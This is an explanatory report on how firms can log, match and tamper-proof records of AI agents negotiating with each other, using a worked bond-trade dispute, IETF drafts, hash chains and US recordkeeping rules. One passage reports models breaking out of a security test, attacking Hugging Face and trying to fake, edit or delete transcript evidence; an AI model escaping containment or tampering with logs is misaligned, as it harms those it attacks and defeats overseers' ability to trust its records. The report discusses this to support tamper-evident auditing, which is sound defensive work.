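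The first two digits give the version of the format. The long string after them is the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole request. The shorter string identifies the step that made the call, and the last two digits indicate whether the caller may have recorded it. Each program logs its own step under the trace identifier, then passes the header on with its own step identifier in place of the caller's. An engineer can later search for the trace identifier and put the steps in order.

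The A2A Protocol's guidance recommends passing this header between clients and servers, so the adviser's and the dealer's logs could contain the same identifier. But the header is unsigned, and a caller can put any value in it. The W3C standard also lets a company start a new trace, for security, when a request enters its network, which would give the two firms different identifiers. Even if the dealer doesn't start a new trace, the adviser's agent makes three separate requests in the bond trade, which may produce three traces. The A2A task ID is a better guide to which messages belong together.

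### Why a trace is a poor transcript

OpenTelemetry is a common way to collect traces, and Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* notes that A2A's Java kit added support for it in February 2026. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model an agent used, the length of its input and output, and the tools it called. Software that follows these conventions leaves out the text of instructions, prompts and answers unless the operator turns it on. This is a sensible default for monitoring, because the text can be long and confidential. But a default trace of the adviser's last bid might show that a certain model ran for four seconds, but not the bid of 98.40. Some monitoring products capture text by default, so a firm has to check what its own product records.

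Even with the text turned on, traces make unreliable business records. Engineers use them to find faults and slow programs, and a sample is usually enough for that. If the dealer kept a random 5% of its traces, it could expect to have traces of about two of the 40 disputed trades. Some systems instead choose after each request finishes, keeping mainly the traces of requests that failed or took too long. A trade that finished quickly at the wrong price would look like a success, so the system would probably discard its trace.

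Firms also tend to delete traces after days or weeks, because old traces take up space and lose their value for debugging. A firm that wants to use trace identifiers as evidence should therefore copy them into an unsampled log that it keeps for longer.

### Defaults and gaps

Defaults vary between software libraries, so the second column describes a plain A2A deployment and not a particular product.

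| Record of the bond trade | Kept by default | Possible with configuration | Not provided by A2A, MCP or AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the six messages | Part or all of the task history, perhaps only in memory | A full archive at each firm | A guarantee that both firms' copies match |
| Who sent each message | The role "user" or "agent" | The authenticated firm, stored with each message; a saved, signed agent card | A standard signature on every message |
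| When each message was sent and received | Perhaps the time of the latest task status | Both times, by each firm's own clock | A time that both firms must accept |
| Authority to pay 98.50 | Nothing | The manager's approval, linked to the task ID; a signed mandate where AP2 applies | A record of approvals given outside the system |
| Why each agent acted | Nothing, or a trace with the model's name and timings | Each firm's own instructions and tool calls, and any reasoning traces its supplier provides | Access to the other firm's material |
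| How long any of it lasts | Until the software restarts or deletes it | A period that the firm chooses | A minimum retention period |

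## What should a log entry contain, and how are two organizations' logs matched?

A2A and MCP leave logging to each firm, so the adviser and the dealer could both keep careful logs and still be unable to compare them. The adviser might file the trade under its A2A task ID while the dealer uses an internal order number. One firm might store the messages word for word and the other only a summary. Engineers have proposed several remedies, but none is a standard yet. The broadest is the audit architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

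### How the audit architecture works

In this design, users, agents and outside services each record what they did, and an auditor combines the records afterwards, without a central observer. The auditor can match the records because each request carries a small audit context, which contains an identifier for the whole job, a reference to the previous event, and the identities of the actor and whoever it is acting for. The context can also include a delegation chain, which lists everyone who has passed authority down to the agent, starting with the user.

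Kühlewind and Birkholz could build on the W3C trace header, but they would have to extend it because it contains no information about identity or authority. They suggest putting the context in web headers or in the access token that an agent presents to a service.

The records come in five types:

- An **interaction record** holds a prompt, an answer, an approval, a refusal or a message between agents. The six bond messages belong here.
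- An **action record** describes something an agent did to another system, such as booking the purchase.
- A **delegation record** shows who gave authority to whom, for what, and with what restrictions.
- An **authorization transition record** shows a change in what an agent may do, what triggered it and who was responsible. The approval of 98.50 is an example.
- A **service record** is an outside service's own entry, such as a data vendor's note of a price look-up. The draft plans a common format for every type except this one.

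Permissions have their own record type because they can change while an agent works. Suppose the manager raised the ceiling from 98.50 to 98.70 on the day of the trade. An auditor who saw only the final figure would conclude that the agent was allowed to pay 98.60. The sequence of authorization records would show whether the manager raised the ceiling before or after the dealer accepted.

The draft's example of the traveler who wanted a cheap flight and got a business-class ticket shows how an auditor uses the record types together. The first interaction record contains the traveler's request. The auditor checks the delegation record at each hand-off to find the first one that differs from that request. If the traveler's own agent asked the booking agency for any available flight, the fault began with that agent. If the agency's agent received a request for a cheap fare but asked the airline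 for business class, the agency is responsible. If the airline's agent received the right request and sold the wrong ticket, its action record would show the mismatch. An authorization record would show whether the traveler had approved the expensive ticket.

All of this depends on each company keeping its part of the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't help when a service refuses to record what happened or when all the participants collude.

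A direct trade also has no obvious party to keep the logs consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives that job to whoever operates the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates several agents. A marketplace might have such an operator, but the adviser's and dealer's agents connect directly, so the two firms would have to agree on which identifiers to keep. The draft offers one arrangement that would suit them, in which each agent has its own audit store and sends its records to the other's store over their existing connection. The adviser would then hold the dealer's entries before any dispute began, though each store would still belong to a firm with money at stake.

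The audit context can reveal that a larger job exists, roughly how big it is, and who took part earlier, so a dealer might learn that the adviser was buying for a particular pension fund. The adviser could avoid this by replacing the delegation chain with an opaque identifier whenever a message leaves the firm and keeping the key in its own store. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, similarly recommends sending only short identifiers that point to protected records. The ceiling of 98.50 should certainly stay out of the headers.

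### Two proposed formats

Kühlewind and Birkholz call the field names in their examples placeholders. Two other drafts are more specific about an entry's contents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a general log of agents' actions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a record of a whole session and is the architecture's main candidate for recording conversations between users and agents.

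The biggest difference is that Sharif's format replaces most text with a hash, a short code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one character changes it.

| What an auditor wants to know | Agent Audit Trail | Verifiable Agent Conversation Records |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Agent's ID and software version, required | Model and its supplier, required; no required ID for the agent |
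| For whom it acted | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| When | Required in every entry | Optional |
| What a message said | Optional fingerprint; the format bans the text itself | Full text, optional |
| What a tool received | Tool's name and a fingerprint of the inputs | Tool's name and the full inputs |
| Why the agent acted | Optional fingerprint of the reasoning | The reasoning, in plain or encrypted form, if the model supplies it |
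| Whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action | Required | No dedicated field |
| What happened | Required: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | Optional status on tool results |
| Which entry in the other firm's log matches | No required field | No required field |

Sharif's format is better at showing that a check came before an action. He added the before-or-after field in August because developers using the first version had pointed out that a log written after a payment could follow the format without proving that anything would have stopped the payment. In the bond trade, an entry written before the bid at 98.40 could show that the adviser's software had compared the bid with the ceiling and allowed it.

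But the format has no entry type for a message to another organization's agent. Its seven types cover tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, referrals to a human, errors, and events such as starting or stopping. The adviser could log its bid as a tool call, but the entry would contain a fingerprint instead of the price. In Sharif's example of a £500 payment, the amount appears only in an optional field for estimated cost. The required result field wouldn't reveal the dispute either, because both firms would have logged the trade as a success.

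Birkholz and colleagues' format keeps the wording, which suits a negotiation much better. But it seems designed for coding assistants, with fields for the working folder, the code repository and the lines of code an agent changed. It labels incoming messages "user" whether they come from a person or another agent, so the adviser would need to add the dealer's name. Timestamps are optional, even though the draft lists them among the things most regulatory frameworks require.

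Both formats allow extra fields, so the two firms could add A2A's task and message IDs. The IDs would help only if both firms added them.

All three drafts are individual submissions, which anyone can make, and the IETF has endorsed none of them. The latest versions date from August 19 (Sharif), August 31 (Birkholz and colleagues) and September 7 (Kühlewind and Birkholz). Each expires after about six months unless a new version replaces it. They also have competitors. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a self-checking archive of an agent's session, and another draft on the IETF's site would put Birkholz and colleagues' records inside vCon, a format for storing conversations. A firm that adopts any of these proposals now may have to convert its logs later.

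### The bond trade in two logs

The entries below use the architecture's record types but include the full wording of each message. Both firms have stored the same A2A task ID and message IDs, shortened here to numbers. Each firm's times come from its own clock. The sixth message is the loosely worded acceptance.

**The adviser's log**

| Entry | Time | Record type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 09:15:00.0 | Authorization transition | Manager allows the agent to buy $5 million face value at up to 98.50 |
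| A2 | 10:02:11.0 | Interaction | Sent message 1: price request |
| A3 | 10:02:12.4 | Interaction | Received message 2: offer at 98.80 |
| A4 | 10:02:13.1 | Interaction | Sent message 3: bid at 98.20 |
| A5 | 10:02:14.5 | Interaction | Received message 4: offer at 98.60 |
| A6 | 10:02:15.2 | Interaction | Sent message 5: bid at 98.40 |
| A7 | 10:02:16.6 | Interaction | Received message 6: "Agreed at the last level" |
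| A8 | 10:02:16.8 | Action | Booked purchase at 98.40 |

**The dealer's log**

| Entry | Time | Record type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10:02:10.2 | Interaction | Received message 1: price request |
| D2 | 10:02:11.4 | Interaction | Sent message 2: offer at 98.80 |
| D3 | 10:02:12.3 | Interaction | Received message 3: bid at 98.20 |
| D4 | 10:02:13.5 | Interaction | Sent message 4: offer at 98.60 |
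| D5 | 10:02:14.4 | Interaction | Received message 5: bid at 98.40 |
| D6 | 10:02:15.6 | Interaction | Sent message 6: "Agreed at the last level" |
| D7 | 10:02:15.8 | Action | Booked sale at 98.60 |

The auditor first collects every entry with the shared task ID. Each message ID should appear once as sent and once as received, and all six do. The auditor then finds that both firms recorded the same text for every message. According to these logs, no message went missing or changed on the way.

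The logs diverge right after message 6, at A8 and D7. The adviser's software interpreted "the last level" as the last price either side had named, 98.40, while the dealer's software interpreted it as the last price the dealer had named, 98.60.

This record probably favors the adviser. In ordinary contract law, a counteroffer usually ends the original offer, so the bid at 98.40 would have ended the dealer's offer of 98.60, leaving 98.40 as the only open offer when the dealer's agent agreed. A court could still find the wording too ambiguous to form a contract.

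The dealer's figure of 98.60 exceeded the approved limit of 98.50 recorded in entry A1. But the adviser's agent never bid more than 98.40, so it broke its limit only if the dealer's reading of message 6 is correct. The auditor should also ask the dealer for its equivalent of A1. If the dealer told its agent to take no less than 98.50, that agent had no authority to accept 98.40.

The dealer has no copy of A1 and might doubt that the adviser wrote it before the trade. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another proposed logging system, describes a similar dispute between two organizations over authority. It concludes that the record must show "who asked whom" across the boundary and that a neutral party must be able to check it without trusting either side. Matching alone is not enough. If the two copies of message 6 had differed, comparing them would have located the problem without showing which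 copy was genuine.

### Clocks that disagree

According to the two logs, the dealer received the price request 0.8 seconds before the adviser sent it, and the reply took one second to arrive. If both messages took equally long, each spent 0.1 seconds in transit and the dealer's clock was 0.9 seconds behind the adviser's.

FINRA's *4590. Synchronization of Member Business Clocks* requires broker-dealers to keep the clocks they use for required records within one second of official US time, as maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-23* describes a stricter 50-millisecond limit for computer clocks that record events in stocks. The rules for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of stock and options orders, set the same limit, but FINRA allows one second for orders that people handle manually. The one-second standard also applies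 to corporate bonds.

A one-second limit on clock error is reasonable for people, but these two agents finished their whole negotiation in less than six seconds. Two dealers could both obey the rule and have clocks almost two seconds apart. An investment adviser that isn't also a FINRA member doesn't have to follow the rule. Sharif proposes that firms raise an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. The 50-millisecond limit for stocks seems a sensible target for agents, since firms already meet it.

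Timestamps are a poor way to order messages, even when the clocks are good. If the auditor sorted the bond entries by time, the dealer would appear to have received the 98.40 bid before the adviser received the 98.60 offer it answered. Message IDs and a reference from each entry to the previous one give the right order regardless of the clocks.

### Missing identifiers and lost context

Without shared IDs, the auditor has to match entries by bond, amount and approximate time. That would work for one trade but could fail for the 40 disputed trades if several involved the same bond on the same morning. Reid and colleagues recommend an ID for each running copy of an agent. If the dealer runs ten copies of its sales agent, an entry labeled only "sales agent" doesn't identify which copy negotiated.

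A single shared identifier may not be enough either. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* distinguishes the path of a request from the path of authority. The manager's one approval of 98.50 might cover three negotiations, each with a different dealer and its own task ID. Each entry therefore needs one identifier for the negotiation and another for the approval behind it.

Sub-agents, which do part of a job for another agent, can break the second link. Suppose the adviser's main agent hands the bargaining to a sub-agent and tells it to "buy $5 million at around 98.50". This turns the strict ceiling into a rough target. If the sub-agent also drops the approval's ID, its bids will carry valid credentials but nothing that connects them to the manager. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a request is more dangerous than one with no credentials, because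 it passes every formal check.

Kühlewind and Birkholz would let agents add names to the delegation chain but never remove or reorder earlier ones. That would preserve the manager's identity but not necessarily the exact limit, so the delegation record should also state the limit as a number, 98.50. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) goes further and proposes that auditors should be able to reconstruct which data each agent used and which agent combined the results. For the adviser, this would include the price look-ups behind each bid.

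### Retries and summaries

Message IDs also matter when the adviser's software resends a bid after a dropped connection. If the second copy has a new ID, the dealer's log seems to show two bids, and the dealer's agent might sell the bond twice. A log should therefore keep the original ID for every attempt and number the attempts separately, so the auditor can see that the adviser made one bid and sent it twice.

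Recording only a summary would also hide the ambiguity that caused the dispute. The adviser's model might summarize message 6 as "dealer accepted our bid", while the dealer's model writes "client took our last offer". Both are plausible readings of the same five words. The record therefore has to include the original wording, with any summary in a separate field. The firms could also avoid the problem by having their software refuse to book a trade unless a confirmation gives the price in a labeled field.

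### The full text or only a fingerprint

The proposals disagree most about how much text to keep. Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs to protect privacy. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents in different organizations, likewise keeps only a fingerprint of what the tool received, along with the agent, model, time and tool. The concern is reasonable, and even Birkholz and colleagues, who keep the text, warn that prompts and tool results can contain passwords, personal data and business secrets.

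Fingerprints work well for comparing logs because neither firm has to show its copy of a message to the other. If the two firms' fingerprints of message 6 match, the wording is the same. But both firms must compute the fingerprint from exactly the same text. Sharif's input fingerprint covers everything that went into the agent for an action, which for the adviser could include private instructions and earlier messages. If it did, it would never match the dealer's fingerprint of the message alone.

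A fingerprint also can't show what a message said. With fingerprints alone, the auditor could have established that both firms held the same sixth message, but not that it contained the words "the last level". Rule 17a-4 also probably requires the dealer to keep copies of the messages themselves. Sharif allows firms to keep the raw text in a separate, restricted system for debugging, with a link to each log entry. For negotiations, firms should treat that system as essential. The text would take up little space, since Sharif estimates that 10,000 log entries a day take up 10 to 20 megabytes, and the bond messages are only a few words each.

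A fingerprint of a short text can reveal the text. Suppose the adviser gave the dealer a fingerprint of its ceiling, to prove later that it had set one. The dealer could compute the fingerprint of each of the 101 possible prices from 98.00 to 99.00, in steps of 0.01, and find the one that matched. The adviser could prevent this by appending a long random number to the price before computing the fingerprint.

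Whether to log reasoning traces is harder to decide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers capture them, including the plans an agent rejected. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can in general reconstruct an agent's reasoning faithfully from other saved data, which is a practical reason to record it at the time. But traces are long and sensitive, and they may not accurately reflect why the model acted. Some suppliers release them only in encrypted form, so the firm would need the supplier's help to read them.

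The dealer doesn't need the adviser's reasoning to match the two logs. A reasonable compromise would therefore be for the adviser to put a fingerprint of the reasoning trace in the log entry and keep the trace itself in its own restricted store.

The adviser has a better reason to keep the full prompt. Entry A1 shows that the manager approved 98.50, but the agent acted on its prompt. If someone had typed 98.70 by mistake or left out the ceiling, only the prompt would show the error.

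## How can an outsider tell whether a log is complete and unaltered?

Comparing the logs of the adviser and the dealer can show where they differ, but not which one is genuine. A log can mislead an outsider in four ways:

- Someone changes an entry later. The adviser edits the dealer's offer of 98.60 to read 98.40.
- Someone deletes an entry later. The dealer removes its agent's acceptance.
- Nobody ever writes the entry. The dealer's agent accepts through a web form that the dealer doesn't record.
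- The entry is false from the start. The adviser's log shows that a manager approved 98.50, but no manager did.

Cryptography can reliably reveal changes to a log and deletions from it if someone other than the log's owner holds a small piece of evidence. It is much less effective at detecting events that were never recorded or entries that were false when written.

AI agents may also tamper with logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an incident this year in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence. A firm should therefore keep its log where its own agents can't alter it.

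### A hash chain over the six messages

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on that entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 32-byte fingerprints. The example here uses a toy function that can be checked by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the price without its decimal point, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. The request counts as 5, for $5 million, and the acceptance counts as 0 because it contains no price.

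| Message | Number added | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if message 4 read 98.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for $5 million | 5 | 005 | 005 |
| 2. Offer at 98.80 | 9880 | 915 | 915 |
| 3. Bid at 98.20 | 9820 | 225 | 225 |
| 4. Offer at 98.60 | 9860 | 435 | 415 |
| 5. Bid at 98.40 | 9840 | 885 | 745 |
| 6. "Agreed at the last level" | 0 | 195 | 215 |

For message 4, the sum is 7 × 225 + 9860 = 11,435, which leaves 435.

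Suppose someone at the adviser changes message 4 to 98.40 after the trade, so that "the last level" can only mean 98.40. If they leave the fingerprints unchanged, an auditor who recomputes the fourth one gets 415 but finds 435 in the log. If they replace 435 with 415, the fifth fingerprint no longer follows from the fourth. To hide the change, they must recompute every fingerprint from message 4 onward, and the chain then ends in 215 instead of 195.

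The toy function would be useless in practice, because someone could change 98.60 to 88.60 without altering any fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A hash chain protects its last entry least, because no later entry depends on it. If the dealer deletes message 6, which is the one in dispute, the remaining five entries still form a valid chain. The tests in *Agent Flight Recorder* show the same weakness. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the hash chain exposed the tampering at every position except the final entry.

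### Lodging the latest fingerprint elsewhere

The adviser can also recompute the whole chain, since it owns the log and the software. *Agent Flight Recorder* takes about 48 microseconds to record an entry, so the adviser could rebuild a million-entry log in under a minute. The new chain would pass every internal check. An outsider can detect the rewriting only if someone beyond the adviser's control already holds the old fingerprint.

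The easiest place to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint is with the counterparty. The adviser's agent could attach the fingerprint to each message it sends, so the bid at 98.40 would include the number 435. If the adviser signed that number, the dealer could later prove that the adviser's log no longer matched it. Message 6 would remain unprotected until the adviser sent something after it, such as a signed confirmation.

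A neutral alternative is a timestamp authority, a service that signs a fingerprint together with the time. The service never receives the text, so the adviser could timestamp the approval of 98.50 without revealing the ceiling. A timestamp from 9:15 would address the dealer's suspicion that the adviser invented the approval after the 10:02 trade.

But a timestamp doesn't show that the approval was the only one. The adviser could have obtained timestamps for two approvals, one at 98.50 and one at 98.70, and later shown only the one that supported its case.

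### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

With a plain chain, the adviser can't easily prove that one entry belongs to a long log, because the auditor has to follow every later link to the lodged fingerprint. A Merkle tree shortens the proof. The firm computes a fingerprint for each entry, then a new fingerprint for each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one remains. That last fingerprint, called the root, depends on every entry.

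The adviser's log of the bond trade has eight entries, A1 to A8, and A7 is the acceptance it received. To prove that A7 is in the log (an inclusion proof), the adviser gives the auditor A7 and three fingerprints: one for A8, one for A5 and A6 together, and one for A1 to A4 together. The auditor computes A7's fingerprint, combines it with the other three in turn, and checks that the result equals the root the adviser lodged earlier. The auditor never sees the ceiling in A1, and a random number in each entry would prevent anyone from guessing it from the fingerprints.

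Doubling the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The log itself would take about 537 megabytes at the 512 bytes per entry that *Agent Flight Recorder* uses.

An inclusion proof shows that A7 was in the log when the adviser lodged the root, but not that the adviser logged everything.

### How one prototype performed

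*Agent Flight Recorder* chains the log entries, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100, and posts a fingerprint of each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. In tests with the trees in place, the prototype detected every edit, deletion and reordering, including those at the final entry.

The trees alone did not expose a fork, in which the owner builds a second, internally valid log from some point onward. Of the tests, this one most resembles an adviser rewriting its own records. The prototype detected all ten forks with the blockchain and none without it.

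The system adds a median delay of 48 microseconds, which is negligible beside a tool call that takes a second, although closing a batch can take about 30 milliseconds. Its entries take up nearly twice as much space as those in a plain log. The tampering tests used artificial data and ran once at each position, so they are better evidence that the mathematics works as expected than that the system would withstand a determined attacker.

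The owner can still rewrite the newest entries until their batch fills, so a short negotiation can end before its record is secure. At one entry per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill, but the whole bond trade took less than six seconds. A firm that used such a system for trading should probably close a batch as soon as each deal ends.

### A blockchain or a timestamp

The best argument for a blockchain is that the two firms don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust, as they would with a timestamp authority or a shared log. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates the cost per 100,000 entries at $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, using assumed fees and a batch size of 100.

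For the bond trade, this advantage is small because the two firms had to exchange credentials before their agents could connect, and they could have named a timestamp authority at the same time. A blockchain also needs some preparation, because the dealer has to know which account belongs to the adviser. It doesn't preserve the messages, so each firm must still store them.

A blockchain offers more than an isolated timestamp. *Agent Flight Recorder* treats the first fingerprint that a known account posts for a batch as genuine, and a later conflicting one as evidence of misbehavior. This would make it harder for the adviser to keep two versions of the history and choose between them later. But a transparency log offers much the same protection, and Brömme, who favors blockchains, accepts that other kinds of log or timestamp could serve if everyone states whom they are trusting.

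Neither source tests a blockchain against a timestamp service. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that where two firms have already agreed on an auditor, the simpler methods "may dominate on cost and simplicity." Most business between companies with a contract fits that description. The case for a blockchain is stronger when agents trade on behalf of strangers and no institution acts as an intermediary.

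### Transparency logs

A transparency log is an append-only log, often run by a third party, that can prove an entry was registered. The idea comes from web security, where public logs of website certificates help expose false ones. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has generalized it. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's design and became a Proposed Standard in June. It is much further through the standards process than the individual drafts on agents' log formats, although it was written mainly for statements about software.

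The adviser would register the approval of 98.50 by signing a statement and sending it to the log's operator. If the text is too sensitive to share, the statement can contain a fingerprint of it instead. The operator checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, so the dealer can check it years later without contacting the operator.

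Birkholz and colleagues require that nobody can modify, delete or reorder registered statements, and that everyone with access sees the same sequence. An auditor can list everything the adviser has registered, so a second approval at 98.70 would appear there, even if only as a fingerprint that the adviser would have to explain.

The operator could show the dealer one version of the log and the adviser another. Some designs guard against this by having independent witnesses each sign the log's current root. The dealer and adviser can then check that they hold the same signed root.

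*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the SCITT standard to AI agents. The company that runs the agent signs a record of each important action, and an independent custodian runs the log. Each record carries a consecutive number and a fingerprint of the previous record. The custodian rejects any record if either is wrong or if it arrives more than 300 seconds after capture. The draft expired in October.

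Numbering helps reveal records that disappear on the way to the custodian. But if compromised capture software ignores message 6 before numbering it, the next record takes that number and no gap appears. Emirdag is therefore too optimistic in arguing that gaps would expose suppression even if the capture software were compromised. Toraman's rival draft, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, is more cautious and forbids anyone to imply that a receipt shows that no action took place outside the recorded system.

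### Receipts signed by the other firm

The other firm is better placed to prove that a message is missing. Suppose both agents sign every message they send and return a signed receipt, containing a fingerprint of the exact wording, for every message they receive. If the dealer leaves message 6, its acceptance, out of its log, the adviser can produce the copy the dealer signed. If the adviser denies receiving it, the dealer can produce the adviser's receipt. Neither firm can then omit a message unnoticed, as long as the other has kept its copy.

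*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) presents Sello, a system built on this principle. Whenever an agent calls a service, the service signs a receipt with its own key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it to a transparency log. The owner finds its receipts using a fingerprint of the agent's access token. Neither the agent nor the company running it holds the service's key, so neither can forge a receipt.

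Each receipt contains fingerprints of both the request and the response. In the bond trade, three receipts from the dealer would cover all six messages, and the last would link the bid at 98.40 to the reply "Agreed at the last level". The adviser could use that receipt against the dealer because the dealer had signed it. The dealer would have no such receipt from the adviser, so firms that negotiate as equals would need to run the system in both directions.

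A dealer might try to disown a receipt by claiming that someone had stolen its key. Under Sello, a receipt remains valid if the log accepted it before the dealer canceled the key, and the dealer can't backdate the time of acceptance.

Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes, regardless of message length. The times exclude the time to reach a real log, because the test used a simulated one. Figuera analyzes possible attacks in theory but doesn't report simulating any.

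The receipts don't cover an agent that avoids the participating services. A log operator could also return only 10 of an owner's 20 receipts, and all 10 would pass every check. Figuera suggests that owners could download the whole log, use several logs, or require the operator to sign a statement that its answer is complete.

The bigger obstacle is that services gain little by signing evidence that others can use against them, and Figuera puts adoption at zero. Counterparties in a negotiation have more reason to sign than most services do, because each wants the other's signature. But one side must still send the last receipt without getting one back. They could reduce that risk by agreeing that no trade is final until both have signed a confirmation.

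### Checking that the recorder was running

Attestation addresses log entries that were never written. Here the term means a hardware-based check, rather than any formal statement that something meets a requirement. A protected chip measures the software a computer has loaded and signs the result. An outsider compares that measurement with the published version of the software.

If the dealer ran all its agents' traffic through a gateway, attestation could show the adviser that the gateway was running unmodified recording software. *Agent Flight Recorder* discusses this as future work. The adviser would have to trust the chip and its key instead of trusting the dealer not to have switched the recorder off. Attestation still wouldn't reveal a message that left by another route, such as a contact form.

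*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) measures how much a recorder misses, which is less common. Its system packs the record of an agent's run into a file and seals it with a signature, a third-party timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In tests, the system rejected all three classes of tampering. It also recorded every expected call to a model or MCP tool in ten trial runs of a software-release task. But on average, the files covered only 65% of the kinds of evidence that each run should have produced.

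Part of the shortfall came from kinds of event that NovaFabric doesn't yet capture. The evaluation also found a bug, since fixed, that had silently dropped three kinds of record. A file with missing records can still have an intact seal, so firms should test their recorders against a list of known events. A dealer, for example, could use a day of practice trades.

NovaFabric also drops or summarizes records when its local storage fills up, so that recording never delays the agent. This suits a software team better than a dealer. In a trial with 314 machines, the collection server lost nothing but accepted only about 62 uploads per second, and the slowest 1% of uploads took at least 26.8 seconds.

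### The SEC's format rule

Until the SEC changed it in 2022, Rule 17a-4(f) required broker-dealers that kept electronic records to store them exclusively in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as write-once, read-many (WORM) storage. The rule began with optical disks, which the SEC allowed because they had this property.

The amendment, published on November 3 (Federal Register, 2022), kept WORM as an option and added an audit-trail alternative, according to the SEC's compliance guide. A broker that chooses the alternative may use ordinary storage, but the system must keep a timestamped trail of every change and deletion so that the original record can be re-created. Under either option, the system must automatically verify that its processes for storing records are complete and accurate. The adviser's rule requires only procedures that reasonably protect electronic records from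 loss and alteration.

WORM storage shows that a record hasn't changed since the dealer stored it, but not that the dealer stored the right text or stored every message. If the dealer's software wrote 98.60 instead of 98.40, WORM would preserve the error. The audit trail shows who changed what and when, but an outsider has to trust that the dealer's system recorded those changes. The rule doesn't require the dealer to give fingerprints of its records to anyone else.

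A hash chain can prove to the adviser that message 4 has changed, but it can't restore the original price. It works well alongside WORM storage, which preserves the original messages, with the latest fingerprint held by a timestamp authority.

| Method | Entry changed later | Entry deleted later | Entry never written | Entry false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that only the owner holds | Exposed unless the owner recomputes the chain | The same, except at the end of the log | Not exposed | Not exposed |
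| Fingerprint lodged with a timestamp authority, blockchain or transparency log | Exposed, for entries made before lodging | Exposed, for entries made before lodging | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Signed messages and receipts | Exposed, if the other firm kept its copy | Exposed, if the other firm kept its copy | Exposed, if the other firm kept its copy | Exposed only if the entry misquotes a message |
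| Hardware attestation | Not exposed | Not exposed | Less likely, on routes that the recorder covers | Not exposed |
| WORM storage | Prevented | Prevented while the broker must keep the record | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Audit trail under Rule 17a-4(f) | Shown, if the trail is intact | Shown, if the trail is intact | Not exposed | Not exposed |

### Collusion and false entries

No method can prove that two cooperating firms logged everything. The adviser and the dealer could negotiate over an unrecorded channel, then have their agents act out a different negotiation with valid signatures, receipts and timestamps. Emirdag acknowledges a similar problem if the company that runs an agent colludes with the log's custodian. Other companies' records offer some protection because, as Figuera points out, a real action often leaves traces with several services. An auditor could look for the data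 vendor's record of a price look-up or the bank's record of the payment. A large enough group could falsify those records too, but the secret becomes harder to keep with each extra participant.

None of these methods can prove that an entry is true. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. Brömme describes a compromised system that suppresses the real message and submits the fingerprint of a harmless substitute. Even a log that accurately records every message may contain false claims. Suppose the dealer's agent had written that another buyer was offering 98.70. Signatures and receipts could prove that the agent made the claim, but the adviser would still have to find out whether the buyer existed.

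## How long should the records be kept, and when must they be deleted?

The methods for protecting a log treat a missing entry as a warning sign, but firms also have lawful reasons to delete entries. Recordkeeping rules set minimum periods, after which a firm may delete a record but usually doesn't have to. Privacy law limits how long a firm may keep information about a person, and an agent's log can fall under both.

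### The minimum periods

| Record | Period | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| US broker-dealer: messages and written agreements | 3 years | The rule names no event; the date of the record is the natural reading |
| US broker-dealer: ledgers and daily lists of purchases and sales | 6 years | The same |
| US investment adviser: messages and order memoranda | 5 years | End of the fiscal year in which the firm made the last entry |
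| US swap dealer: written quotes, bids and offers | 5 years | Creation of the record |
| US swap dealer: recorded calls | 1 year | Date of the call |
| US swap dealer: terms of the swap | Life of the swap plus 5 years | The 5 years run from the end of the swap |
| EU investment firm under MiFID II: messages about trades | 5 years, or up to 7 if the regulator asks | Creation of the record |
| Organization using a high-risk AI system in the EU: the system's logs | At least 6 months | Presumably the creation of each entry |
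| Contract claim in New York or England | 6 years | Usually the breach |
| Claim over a sale of goods in most US states | 4 years | Usually the breach |
| Contract claim in Germany | 3 years | End of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant knew, or should have known, about it |

The last three rows are limitation periods, which are deadlines for suing. They don't require anyone to keep records, but a firm that deletes its messages before the deadline may have to defend a claim without them.

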